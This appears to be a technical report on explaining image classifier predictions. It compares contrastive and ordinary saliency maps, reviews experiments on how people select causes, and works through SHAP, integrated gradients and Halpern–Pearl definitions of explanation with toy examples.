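Wang and Wang proposed the weighted subtraction as a general method and proved that, for gradient methods, it amounts to differentiating the probability. In one of their examples, a network gives a bird photograph a probability of 0.731 of being a northern fulmar and 0.221 of being a black-footed albatross. Ordinary Grad-CAM highlights the bird for both species. Blurring the pixels that Grad-CAM marks as evidence against the albatross should raise the albatross probability, but it fell below 0.05. When they used the contrastive map to choose the pixels instead, the probability rose to 0.835.

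Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the main experiments with their own code. For the blurring test, they trained a VGG-16 network to recognise 200 species of bird and used only photographs where the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. They dropped the final ReLU from Grad-CAM so that the map could show evidence against a class as well as for it. They then kept either the positive or the negative regions sharp, blurred the rest, and measured how the network divided its probability between the two most likely classes.

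| Regions kept sharp | Share of that class, intact photograph | With the ordinary map | With the contrastive map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| for the leading class | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| against the leading class | 0.712 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| for the second class | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| against the second class | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The rows for the second class are the most informative. With the ordinary map, keeping the regions that supposedly favour this class raises its share to 0.461, but keeping those that supposedly count against it also raises its share, to 0.402. Blurring most of a photograph probably pushes the two classes towards an even split whichever regions are kept, and the ordinary map does little better than that. With the contrastive map, keeping the favourable regions raises the share to 0.759 and keeping the unfavourable ones lowers it to 0.199, as it should.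 Replacing the blurred pixels with black or an average colour gave similar results.

Eriksson and colleagues also confirmed the result of an experiment on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, in which they changed pixels slightly in the direction given by each map. Ordinary gradients mainly raised the logit, whereas the weighted gradients raised the probability and the accuracy. They note that this is expected, since a direction computed from the probability should raise the probability. The results in the table are also to be expected to some extent, for the same reason. The table shows that the two kinds of map explain different things on real networks and that the contrastive map explains why one class beat another, but not that the contrastive map is a better account of the network in general.

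The reproduced heatmaps did not match the published ones. Their negative areas were much larger, and ordinary Grad-CAM marked more area against the class than for it in every picture selected, whereas Wang and Wang had reported the reverse. Eriksson and colleagues suspect that the two teams drew the maps differently, but the original paper doesn't describe its procedure. It also contained a faulty equation and gave the size of the pixel changes as a third of the actual value. When Eriksson and colleagues tried Grad-CAM on a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that processes an image as a set of patches, most of the maps made no sense with or without the contrast, though another gradient-based method did better.

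The contrastive map's advantage also mostly disappears when one class dominates. On photographs where the second class had a probability below 0.1, keeping the positive regions left the leading class with a share of 0.981 using the ordinary map and 0.979 using the contrastive one. Eriksson and colleagues think the gradients of the many unlikely classes largely cancel out, leaving little to subtract. For a confident prediction, comparing the leading class with all the others therefore adds almost nothing, and a user should name a specific foil. They suggest doing this for a misclassified image, where the obvious foil is the correct class.

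Both teams also subtracted the plain average of the other classes' maps and got heatmaps almost identical to the ordinary ones, so the average must be small. In practice, ordinary Grad-CAM on these networks was therefore already close to contrasting each bird with the average of the other 199, which does little to explain why the prediction wasn't one particular other species, such as a fulmar.

### Do the maps change when the class does?

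A map that distinguishes between classes should change when the class changes. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested this in *CASE*. For each photograph, they made maps for the two most likely classes, took the brightest 5% of pixels in each, and measured how many pixels the two sets shared. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below half. They tested five existing methods from the Grad-CAM family on four networks trained on ImageNet, using only photographs that the network classified correctly. Two of the methods, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM, use masking instead of derivatives.

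| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Ablation-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| LayerCAM | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Score-CAM | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| CASE | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Half is a lenient threshold, so failing to meet it counts strongly against a method. Every method passed on DenseNet, but even that result depends on which layer the maps come from. Williamson and colleagues had used a layer in which fewer than 20 channels were active for a typical class. When they switched to the network's final normalisation layer, where nearly all the channels are active, every method except Score-CAM and CASE failed.

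Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because two random maps would share about 5% of their brightest pixels and pass easily. Williamson and colleagues therefore also masked the highlighted pixels to see how far the network's confidence fell. CASE did about as well as the other methods on three of the networks, but on VGG, masking the pixels chosen by either LayerCAM or Score-CAM lowered confidence significantly more than masking those chosen by CASE.

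CASE, the last row of the table, is their own method. It takes the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target, averages their gradients, and removes from the target's gradient whatever points in the same direction as that average. This sounds like the subtraction derived above, but it differs in an important way. If v is the target's gradient and u is the average gradient of the confused classes, CASE computes (leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero)

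v − ( (v · u) / (u · u) ) u

where the dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The coefficient in front of u is usually not 1, so whatever the classes share doesn't cancel exactly. Applied to the toy's input gradients, with husky as the only confused class, the formula gives about (−0.44, 1.78, −0.44). Fur now counts against wolf, although it makes no difference between wolf and husky. After adding 5f − 3s to every logit, the result is (0.14, 1.86, 0.49), and fur counts in favour. CASE does put most of the weight on snow in both cases, and its maps do vary with the class, but they still depend on a shift that has no effect on the predictions.

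### Why logit maps look sensible anyway

If logit gradients can be arbitrary, it is puzzling that in ordinary networks they so often trace the outline of the object. Srinivas and Fleuret's explanation is that a softmax classifier contains an implicit model of what images look like. One can use the logits to define a joint probability of an image x and a class i:

p(x, i) = exp(y_i(x)) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the total 1. Working out the probability of the class given the image from this formula returns the ordinary softmax. If the classes are equally common, the gradient of the logit is then the gradient of log p(x | i), so it shows which changes would make the image more typical of class i.

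The formula for log p_t splits the logit's gradient into two parts, one for the class and one for how typical the image is overall:

∇y_t = ∇log p_t + ∇log Σₖ exp(yₖ)

In the toy example, the map (2, 3, 2) is the sum of about (0.01, 0.57, 0) for the class and (1.99, 2.43, 2) for typicality, so most of it is unrelated to why wolf won. Adding g changes only the typicality part, so the predictions stay the same. A logit map that outlines the whole animal may reflect what pictures of animals look like.

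To test this, Srinivas and Fleuret trained versions of a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One had a training penalty that brought its implicit model closer to the real distribution of images, and another had a penalty that moved it further away. They checked that the penalties worked by generating images from each network and asking a separate classifier to recognise them. It recognised 73% of the images from the first network, 16% from the second, and 59% from an ordinary one. The first network's logit gradients were the best at identifying pixels that could be replaced without hurting accuracy, while the second network's were the worst and looked the noisiest.

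They also used each network's gradients to explain the ordinary network, and the gradients of the network with the better image model did this better than the ordinary network's own. This result is easier to explain if a logit map mainly reflects the data than if it mainly describes the network it came from.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. A network trained with a simpler penalty that only kept its gradients small generated even more recognisable images (80%) and gave similarly good maps. Smoothness might therefore explain part of these results. Srinivas and Fleuret also don't know why ordinary training should produce a good implicit model. Even so, they advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers.

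### Matching the map to the question

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting maps by the question they answer. One axis separates pointwise questions ("Why husky?") from contrastive ones ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"), and the other separates questions about single classes from questions about groups ("Why dog?"). Users can combine the axes to ask "Why car and not truck?" or "Why a sports car and not another kind of car?" Standard Grad-CAM and integrated gradients are pointwise in this taxonomy.

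They adapt a method to a new question by applying it to a different score. To compare one class with another, they use the difference between the two scores. To compare a class with a group, they subtract the sum of the group's scores from the class's score. This causes a problem with logits, which they use in their worked Grad-CAM example, because a shift common to all the logits does not cancel when several are subtracted from one. In the toy example, wolf minus the sum of husky and cat has the gradient (−1, 2, −2), which counts fur against wolf. Dividing the sum by the number of classes in the group would fix this.

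They also propose four new scores for judging maps, and find that all the methods score higher on questions about groups than on questions about single classes. They conclude that groups are easier to explain. This doesn't follow, because the four scores use different formulas and aren't on a common scale. The taxonomy is useful without the scores, since the user has to state a foil before choosing a map.

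Here is how the different choices work out for the toy classifier at (1, 1, 1).

| Quantity behind the map | Foil | Map (ears, snow, fur) | Map after adding 5f − 3s to every logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wolf logit | none | (2, 3, 2) | (2, 0, 7) |
| wolf logit minus husky logit | husky | (0, 2, 0) | unchanged |
| log-odds of wolf | any other class, the closest rivals counting most | (0.05, 2.05, 0) | unchanged |
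| wolf logit minus the average of the others | all other classes equally | (0.5, 2.5, 0) | unchanged |
| wolf logit minus the sum of the others | all other classes, unbalanced | (−1, 2, −2) | (−1, 5, −7) |
| CASE formula, with husky as the confused class | husky, inexactly | (−0.44, 1.78, −0.44) | (0.14, 1.86, 0.49) |

The gradient of the probability has the same pattern and the same foil as the gradient of the log-odds. Integrated gradients can use any of these quantities, and it also contrasts the input with a baseline. For the wolf logit minus the husky logit, with a blank photograph (all features zero) as the baseline, it attributes 2 to snow and 0 to the other features. This accounts for the whole change in the gap, from −1 for the blank photograph to 1 for this one. For the wolf logit alone, it explains why that logit is higher for this photograph than for the blank one, but it doesn't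 compare wolf with husky.

Even a properly contrastive map meets the criterion only for scores. To meet it for labels, an explanation must also give feature values that would produce the foil, and a gradient doesn't supply them. In the toy example, we can calculate the threshold for snow from the gap and its slope, but only because the logits are linear. In a deep network, the slope may change a lot between the original image and the point where the label changes.

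## Which of the contributing features should be named?

Stating a foil removes the features that are irrelevant to the question, but it can still leave too many. In the toy classifier, ears and snow both help wolf score higher than cat. In a deep network, thousands of pixels may help one class score higher than another, and few readers want the whole list.

Philosophers and psychologists use the term causal selection for singling out one or a few of an event's many causes as worth naming. Suppose lightning strikes a dead tree and sets a forest on fire. The fire needed oxygen as much as it needed lightning, but people say that the lightning caused it. As Quillien and Lucas point out in *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection* (2024), someone could know every causal fact about the fire and still not know which cause to name. The Halpern–Pearl definition of an actual cause excludes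 the colour of the trees, which made no difference to the fire, but it doesn't distinguish lightning from oxygen.

John Stuart Mill argued in 1843 that the real cause, strictly speaking, is the whole set of conditions. The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that people pick out whatever departs from the normal course of things, and Germund Hesslow argued in 1988 that the choice depends on which other case one has in mind for comparison. David Lewis wrote in 1973 that he had nothing to say about such "invidious discrimination" among causes, and his theory treats them all equally. According to Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* (2025), many philosophers ignored selection because they thought it merely reflected the concerns of a particular audience. Experiments have since shown that people select causes in fairly regular ways.

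### Unusual causes and ordinary ones

A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors should buy their own. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist needs to write down an important message but has no pens left. People who read this story tend to say that the professor caused the problem. They are less inclined to say so if the rules let professors take pens too, even though professors take pens just as often in both versions.

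Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, call this effect abnormal inflation. An event counts as abnormal if it is rare or breaks a rule, and both kinds of abnormality seem to affect causal judgments in the same way. In the pen story, the problem would not have arisen without both people. Icard and colleagues predicted an opposite effect, abnormal deflation, for cases where either cause would have been enough on its own. In those cases, they expected people to see an abnormal event as less of a cause than a normal one.

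They tested the prediction in two online experiments with 480 participants each. In one of the stories, Billy and Suzy walk into a room at the same time and set off a motion detector. Suzy should be there in every version, but Billy should be there only in some. The detector responds to one person in some versions and only to two in others. Each participant read one version of one story and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that Billy caused the outcome. The second experiment used rare events instead of broken rules. These are the average ratings of the cause that varied:

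| Kind of abnormality | Outcome needs both causes: abnormal | Outcome needs both causes: normal | Either cause is enough: abnormal | Either cause is enough: normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| breaks a rule | 5.61 | 3.37 | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| rare | 5.58 | 4.58 | 3.89 | 4.67 |

Deflation appeared in both experiments, though it was smaller than inflation. It is hard to explain if people call rule-breakers causes because they blame them, since Billy is no less to blame for breaking a rule when the detector needs only one person. Blame may still play some part, because breaking a rule raised the rating by less in the one story with a good outcome. The second experiment is slightly weaker than the first because nearly a quarter of its participants failed a comprehension check.

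The pattern also appears when people choose between causes instead of rating them. In *Inference From Explanation* (2021), Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg showed people animated clips and had them choose which of two causes better explained the outcome. When the outcome needed both causes, 89% chose the abnormal one, but only 32% did when either was enough. *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* reports both inflation and deflation when the probabilities vary in small steps.

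Kirfel and colleagues also found that listeners use the pattern in reverse. They told participants which cause someone else had named and asked which of two scenarios that person had seen. If the outcome needed both causes, participants inferred that the named cause was the unusual one. If either cause was enough, they tended to infer that it was the usual one, but with less confidence. A true explanation can therefore mislead. If a program names ears only because they have the largest weight, its user may conclude that the ears were unusual. The experiment had a human explainer, so it doesn't show whether people interpret a program's output in the same way.

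### Measuring how good a cause is

A game from Quillien and Lucas's paper makes the proposed explanations easy to compare. A player draws one ball from each of two boxes. The first box holds one green ball and nine black ones, and the second holds four blue balls and six black ones. The player draws the green ball and a blue one, and wins. Did the player win because of the green ball or because of the blue one?

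Icard and colleagues suggest that people answer by imagining how else things might have gone, and that normal possibilities come to mind more often than abnormal ones. When people imagine the cause absent, they check whether it was necessary, meaning that the outcome would not have occurred without it if everything else had stayed the same. When they imagine the cause present, they check whether it would have been sufficient, letting the other conditions vary. The strength of C as a cause of E is then

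κ(C, E) = (1 − P(C)) × N + P(C) × S

where P(C) is the probability of imagining C, N is the strength of its necessity, and S is the strength of its sufficiency.

Suppose the player needs both coloured balls to win. Each was necessary, so N is 1. Each is sufficient only if the other turns up, so S is the probability P(A) of the other ball. The formula becomes 1 − P(C) + P(C)P(A), and if people imagine the draws in proportion to their real odds, the scores are

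- green: 1 − 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94
- blue: 1 − 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64

Now suppose either ball is enough to win. Neither was necessary, because the player would have won with the other anyway, so N is 0. Each is sufficient, so S is 1. The formula reduces to P(C), which is 0.10 for green and 0.40 for blue. The rare green ball is the better cause under the first rule and the worse one under the second, as in the experiments.

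Quillien and Lucas propose a different measure. On their account, people also imagine alternative rounds, but these stay close to what actually happened. For each draw, people copy the actual result with probability s and otherwise imagine a fresh draw at the usual odds. A ball that the player really drew therefore turns up in the imagined rounds with probability

s + (1 − s) × usual probability

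The strength of a cause is the correlation, across the imagined rounds, between drawing that ball and winning. If g and b are the imagined probabilities of green and blue, the correlation for green works out as

- √( b(1 − g) / (1 − gb) ) if the player needs both balls
- √( g(1 − b) / (g + b − gb) ) if either is enough

Swapping g and b gives the formulas for blue. The value of s that best fitted Quillien and Lucas's new experiments was 0.73, which makes g about 0.76 and b about 0.84. If the player needs both, green scores 0.75 and blue scores 0.58. If either is enough, green scores 0.36 and blue scores 0.46. The two measures agree about this game, so deciding between them requires more complicated cases.

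### Which measure fits people better?

In the first of Quillien and Lucas's experiments, a player drew one ball from each of four boxes and needed three coloured balls. In two boxes one ball in ten was coloured, and in the other two nine in ten were. The player drew a coloured ball from all four, so no single draw was necessary. The necessity–sufficiency measure gives higher scores to the coloured balls from the boxes where they were common, but participants gave higher ratings to those from the boxes where they were rare, averaging 6.45 against 5.35 on a nine-point scale. Only 37 people took part, but the difference was clear.

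The second experiment had three boxes, with one, ten and nineteen coloured balls out of twenty, and players needed two coloured balls to win. When the player drew three coloured balls, participants rated the ball from the middle box highest (6.52, against 5.52 for the rare ball and 5.12 for the common one). When the player drew a black ball from the box with nineteen coloured ones, participants rated the rare ball higher than the middle one (7.65 against 6.36). The correlation measure predicts this switch, because a black ball in the actual round makes imagined rounds with a black ball more common, and in those rounds the player can't win without the rare ball.

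In another experiment, a ball fell past flippers that could send it into a bucket or off the screen. Participants gave the top flipper slightly less credit when the flipper on the side the ball never reached usually pointed towards a bucket (5.91) than when it usually pointed away (6.10). The necessity–sufficiency measure does not account for this influence.

The table gives the correlation between each measure's predictions and people's average ratings.

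| Experiment | Correlation measure | Necessity–sufficiency measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| three boxes | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| boxes with two colours that count differently | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| flippers | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Each figure is based on only five or eight averages, and Quillien and Lucas chose s for each measure using these same experiments. On individual ratings, the two measures practically tied in the middle row, and the correlation measure did better in the other two rows.

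Woodward thinks the three-box results have a simpler explanation, which is that people find the most probable way of winning and name its less probable member. When all three balls drawn are coloured, the most probable winning pair is the middle and common balls, and the less probable of these is the middle one. If the common box yields a black ball, only the rare and middle balls remain, and the less probable is the rare one. The same procedure gives the right answer for the four boxes, a case Woodward doesn't discuss. However, it only picks out one cause and doesn't predict how highly people will rate each of them, which the two measures try to do.

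Other evidence favours the necessity–sufficiency measure. When an outcome needs both causes, the formula implies that making one cause abnormal raises its score in proportion to 1 − P(A), where A is the other cause, so the increase should be larger when A is abnormal too. Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022), in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, tested this on 1,000 people with stories about broken rules and on 3,000 with stories about faulty parts. Breaking a rule raised an agent's rating by 2.75 points if the other agent had also broken one, and by 2.30 if not. For faulty parts, the increases were 1.55 and 0.98. The correlation measure predicts this pattern only in special circumstances.

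But the necessity–sufficiency measure also implies that when either cause is enough to produce the outcome, the normality of one shouldn't affect how people rate the other. Icard and colleagues cite experiments that found no such effect. *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* reports instead that people rate a cause lower when the other is more likely, as the correlation measure predicts.

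Absences are also a problem for the necessity–sufficiency measure. Woodward describes an experiment in which a ball went through a gate only if two other balls both hit it, and a barrier blocked each of those two. Either barrier was enough to keep the ball from going through, so the measure predicts that people will name the barrier that usually blocks. Instead, they chose each barrier half the time. This matters for classifiers because explanations of their predictions often cite absences, such as the absence of fatigue in the flu example.

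In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026), Rehder, Zheng and colleagues tested a more realistic case, in which causes usually but not always produce their effects. They taught 47 students how four hormones in mice affect one another. Hormone A tends to produce B, and either B or C tends to produce D. Each student made 56 judgments, including how far the presence or absence of D was due to one of the other hormones. The team compared four models that all used the correlation measure for selection but differed in their account of how people imagine alternatives.

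The two best models correlated at about 0.95 with the average selection ratings, but all four failed to fit part of the data. For a mouse with all four hormones, even the best two rated the causes of D too low, especially A, which acts only through B. The fit to individual students was much weaker, at about 0.73. Students differed widely in how close their imagined alternatives stayed to the actual mouse, and the median value of s was only 0.26, far below 0.73. The study didn't include the necessity–sufficiency measure, so it doesn't settle which measure best predicts the causes people select.

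There is good evidence for inflation and deflation when two causes are both present. It is still unclear which mental process produces them, or how people judge cases with more causes, absences or uncertain links. A designer of explanations can rely on the basic pattern without choosing a formula.

### What selection is for

Copying people's habits is a good idea only if the habits serve a purpose. Woodward considers several purposes and finds that each fits much of the evidence.

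One purpose of naming a cause is to find the best intervention. If a fire needs both dry leaves and a lit match, and dry leaves are nearly always there, then adding a match will start a fire, and removing either will prevent one. Naming the rare cause is therefore better for starting fires and no worse for preventing them. But suppose a common disease and a rare one are each enough to kill. Preventing the common one saves more people, and either would do for someone who wanted to cause a death, so it is better to name the common cause. How easy a cause is to change should matter too, since nobody can do much about some rare causes, such as lightning.

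*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) reaches the same pattern by considering which cause a speaker should name to help a listener who has to act on incomplete knowledge. The speaker should name the rarer cause if the effect needs both, and the more common one if either is enough.

Another purpose is attribution. If either of two diseases could have produced a patient's symptoms, a doctor who knows nothing else should suspect the more common one. When either of two causes would be enough, people may reason this way even if they know both were present. When both causes are needed, as when a fire needs a match and leaves, Woodward suggests that people instead ask what would most likely have prevented the fire. A match is missing more often than leaves are, so they pick the match.

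The third purpose is finding robust causes, which would produce the effect in many different circumstances. Here Woodward thinks the cause people name may differ from the one they ought to name. Suppose malnutrition doesn't kill by itself but makes any of many infections fatal. Each particular infection is rarer than malnutrition, so the infection scores higher on the necessity–sufficiency measure, and the people who fill in death certificates very likely name it too. But if this infection had not killed the patient, another might well have. Treating the malnutrition would do more good than preventing one infection, so Woodward thinks there is a strong case for naming malnutrition. Woodward knows of no experiment on which cause people choose in such cases.

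The badly trained wolf classifier, which also responded to light backgrounds without snow, raises the same issue. In one photograph, the unusual cause of the prediction might be a snowdrift. A developer who corrected only for snowdrifts might later find the classifier labeling a husky on a pale beach as a wolf. Naming the light background would be more useful, even if the snowdrift is more noticeable.

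### The selection criterion

The criterion of naming "the few features that a person would single out" can now be made more exact. An explanation should take the features that distinguish the prediction from its foil and order them by a stated standard of normality. The least normal should come first if the prediction needed all of them, and the most normal if any one was enough. An explainer with a stated purpose, such as repairing the model, can depart from this order if another feature is a more robust cause or a better target for a change. The criterion allows more than one cause, and *Plural Causes* reports that people sometimes select several.

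### Do gradient maps take account of what is normal?

A plain gradient depends on the model and one input, and doesn't show how common the input's features are. Two features with equal derivatives get equal scores even if one appears in every photograph and the other in one out of a thousand. Feature frequencies in the training data may have affected the derivatives, but the derivatives don't record them separately.

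Integrated gradients and SHAP compare the input with one or more reference inputs, and this can bring in a standard of normality. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) connects such methods with Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's norm theory (1986), which holds that people judge what is normal by summarising examples they remember or imagine. Averaging a model's output over a set of reference inputs is a rough mechanical counterpart.

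The two-box game illustrates this if we treat it as a small model that outputs 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with the frequencies in the boxes as SHAP's reference distribution. The following comparison is this report's own calculation.

If the player needs both balls, the expected output is 0.04 before either ball is known. It rises to 0.4 if only green is known, to 0.1 if only blue is known, and to 1 if both are. Green therefore adds 0.36 if it comes first and 0.9 if it comes second, which averages to 0.63. Blue adds 0.06 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, which averages to 0.33, so SHAP gives more credit to green, the rarer ball, as people do.

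If either ball is enough, the expected output starts at 0.46 and rises to 1 as soon as one coloured ball is known. The ball revealed first adds 0.54 and the other adds nothing, so SHAP gives each ball 0.27, although people would favour blue.

The result doesn't depend on these particular odds. If g and b are now the real probabilities of the two balls, SHAP gives green

- ½(1 − g)(1 + b) if the player needs both
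- ½(1 − g)(1 − b) if either is enough

Blue's score is the same with g and b swapped. If the player needs both balls, the rarer ball always gets the higher score, and if either is enough, the two always tie. SHAP also responds correctly to how common the other ball is. A more common blue ball raises green's score if the player needs both and lowers it if either is enough. But SHAP gets deflation wrong, because when either ball is enough, making green more common lowers green's score, whereas the people in Icard and colleagues' experiments gave the normal cause a higher rating.

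Gradient methods also need an output for inputs between 0 and 1. The simplest choices are g × b if the player needs both balls and g + b − gb if either is enough, where g and b now stand for the inputs. This choice affects the gradient results but not SHAP's, which use only complete draws.

| Measure | Both needed: green | Both needed: blue | Either enough: green | Either enough: blue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
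| necessity–sufficiency | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| correlation, s = 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| plain gradient | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| integrated gradients, baseline (0.1, 0.4) | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| SHAP | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The attributions from integrated gradients don't depend on the odds when the baseline is zero, the equivalent of the usual black image, but they match SHAP's when the baseline is the average draw. A gradient method can therefore reproduce inflation, but only if someone supplies the frequencies through the baseline.

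The second rule describes the model correctly when it scores the two features equally. If the aim is to divide credit, equal shares are reasonable for two balls that would each have won the game. But a developer who wants to know which of two sufficient features will cause more errors in future needs to know which is more common, and equal scores don't show that. Similarly, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that ranking the reasons for refusing a credit application by their Shapley values is justified only if "reasons" means the factors most responsible for the difference between the applicant and the reference.

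### Whose standard of normality?

Choosing a baseline also means choosing a foil. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) interprets SHAP values as an answer to "Why this output rather than the average output?", and warns that the average may not be the output for any input. In the game the average is 0.04, but a player either wins or loses. Comparing the input with particular reference cases avoids this problem. *The Explanation Game* (2019) argues that the person asking for the explanation should choose these cases, because they determine which question the explanation answers.

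The choice of reference group can change the explanation completely. The toy classifier scores wolf above cat by e + 3s, where e is ears and s is snow. For a linear score like this, SHAP multiplies each weight by the difference between the feature's value and its average in the reference group. In the table, the photograph is again (1, 1, 1). The averages are invented, and ears average 0.5 in every group.

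| Reference group | Average snow | Credit to ears | Credit to snow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all training photographs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| photographs classified as wolf | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| photographs classified as husky | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.85 |
| a user's own photographs, all taken in snow | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The training data are the obvious default reference, and they suit a general question about why this photograph scored unusually high. But they can also mislead. In an example from *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021), a feature seems to protect an applicant from rejection only because the applicant is compared with the training-set average. The paper recommends counterfactual cases as the reference for people who want to know what to change.

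Using the predicted class as the reference is risky if the aim is to find faults. Snow is normal for a wolf in the bad wolf classifier's training photographs, so it gets little or no credit, even though the developer needs to know about it. The user's own experience can also hide the role of snow, because someone who only photographs animals in snow won't find it remarkable and may never discover that it decides the label.

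Photographs classified as husky are a better reference group for "Why wolf rather than husky?", because they show what is normal for the foil. The reference group can also be narrower. If someone refused credit wants to learn from the decision, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* favours a reference close to the boundary between refusal and acceptance over an applicant who passed easily. A reference near the boundary shows the standard the person failed to meet, whereas an outstanding applicant would also differ in ways that didn't matter.

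When features tend to occur together, the explanation also depends on how the unknown features are varied. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends explaining the model itself with the marginal distribution, which varies the unknown features without regard to the known ones. The conditional distribution, which keeps features in realistic combinations, suits explanations of the wider system that the model belongs to. But like the weight of evidence, the conditional distribution can give credit to trees that the classifier ignores if they tend to appear with snow. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) found that different ways of setting up the Shapley value produce very different attributions, and that some give credit to features the model never uses. The marginal version is safer for explaining one prediction, though it may give the model combinations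 of features that never occur.

Normality also depends on what ought to happen, which a reference group drawn from data does not capture. If most patients in a hospital's records received more than the recommended dose of a drug, a baseline taken from those records makes the overdose look normal, though a doctor who knows the guidelines would single it out.

A designer can instead select the features to name in a separate step, after the attribution method has run. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) does this with written prompts for explanations aimed at students. One prompt specifies causes that are abnormal, recent and within the student's control. This allows for norms that aren't in the data, and control matters to a student who wants to do better. But the prompt always specifies abnormal causes. If missing lectures and skipping homework were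 each enough for a prediction that a student will fail, an explanation that followed the prompt would name whichever was less usual, while the experiments on deflation suggest that people would name the more usual one.

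## Must the named features be necessary, sufficient or both?

People tend to name the least usual cause when an outcome needed several causes together, and the most usual cause when any one would have been enough. Following this pattern requires knowing which case applies, and a ranked list of features doesn't show that.

A set of input features is necessary for a prediction if changing their values, and nothing else, would have changed the label. The set is sufficient if the model gives the same label whenever those features have their actual values, whatever the other features are within a stated range. Someone who has been refused a loan needs to know which features were necessary, because those are what would have to change. Sufficiency matters to a doctor wondering whether the next patient with the same symptoms will get the same label.

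In the toy classifier at (1, 1, 1), snow is both necessary and sufficient for the label wolf. Lowering snow below 0.5 changes the label to husky, and keeping it at 1 guarantees wolf for every value of ears and fur. Ears and fur are neither necessary nor sufficient, even together. Setting both to 0 leaves the label at wolf, and setting both to 1 doesn't guarantee it, because the classifier labels the same photograph without snow as husky.

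The two requirements coincide here because the label depends on a single feature. They come apart as soon as two features combine. Consider two small functions whose inputs range from 0 to 1, and count an output of 1 as "yes":

- both needed: A(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- either enough: B(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

At (1, 1) both functions output 1. If x₁ drops to 0, A falls to 0 but B stays at 1. Each input is therefore necessary but not sufficient in A, and sufficient but not necessary in B. If the explanation for either output is "because x₁ was 1", a listener may wrongly think that x₁ was enough in A, or that removing x₁ would have changed the result in B.

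### Halpern and Pearl's definition of explanation

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, build a definition of explanation on top of their definition of an actual cause. The new ingredient is a listener, whom they represent by the set of situations that the listener considers possible. A statement explains an outcome to this listener if it meets four conditions:

1. The outcome occurs in every situation the listener considers possible, so the listener already accepts that it happened.
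2. In each of those situations where the statement is true, it includes an actual cause of the outcome.
3. No part of the statement would meet the second condition by itself.
4. The statement is news, meaning that the listener considers it possible but doesn't yet know it.

Their main example has the same structure as A and B. Two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest, and the listener thinks lightning or a campfire might also have started the fire. If one match is enough to burn the forest down, either arsonist alone is an explanation. If the fire needs both matches, only the two arsonists together are an explanation, because a listener told about one would still have to look for the other.

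The fourth condition makes the explanation depend on what the listener already knows. In an example that Halpern and Pearl take from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, Mr Johansson has lung cancer. Someone who knows that he worked with asbestos needs to hear that asbestos causes cancer, while someone who already knows that asbestos causes cancer needs to hear that he worked with it.

Halpern's 2016 revision of the definition separates the two requirements more clearly. The sufficiency clause requires that making the statement true would bring about the outcome in every situation the listener considers possible. The necessity clause requires that some part of the statement belongs to an actual cause wherever the statement and the outcome both hold. The statement must still be minimal. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) counts an explanation the listener already knew as a trivial explanation.

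The necessity clause does not require that changing the named feature alone would change the output. In function B, "x₁ is 1" satisfies the clause because x₁ is part of a larger cause ("x₁ and x₂ are both 1"), and both features would have to change to alter the output. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, defend this with the example of an election that a candidate wins if at least one of three people votes for them. On Halpern's definition, each vote cast is an explanation of the win. A stricter reading by Mothilal and colleagues requires part of the explanation to be a complete cause in every situation. The only explanation is then that all three people voted for the candidate, which seems wrong when one vote is enough.

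To apply the definition to an image classifier, Chockler and Halpern treat the pixels as variables that don't influence one another and the label as a function of them, so each possible image is a situation. They prove that under these assumptions, if some image gets a different label, any minimal set of pixels that meets the sufficiency clause also meets the necessity clause. For an ordinary classifier, an explanation is therefore a minimal set of pixels that guarantees the label across the images the listener considers possible.

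More than one set of features may be sufficient. Chockler and Halpern consider a photograph of a cat, where the possible images are the original and all partly covered versions of it. They suggest that the ears and nose might be enough for the label "cat", or the tail and hind paws, or the front paws and fur.

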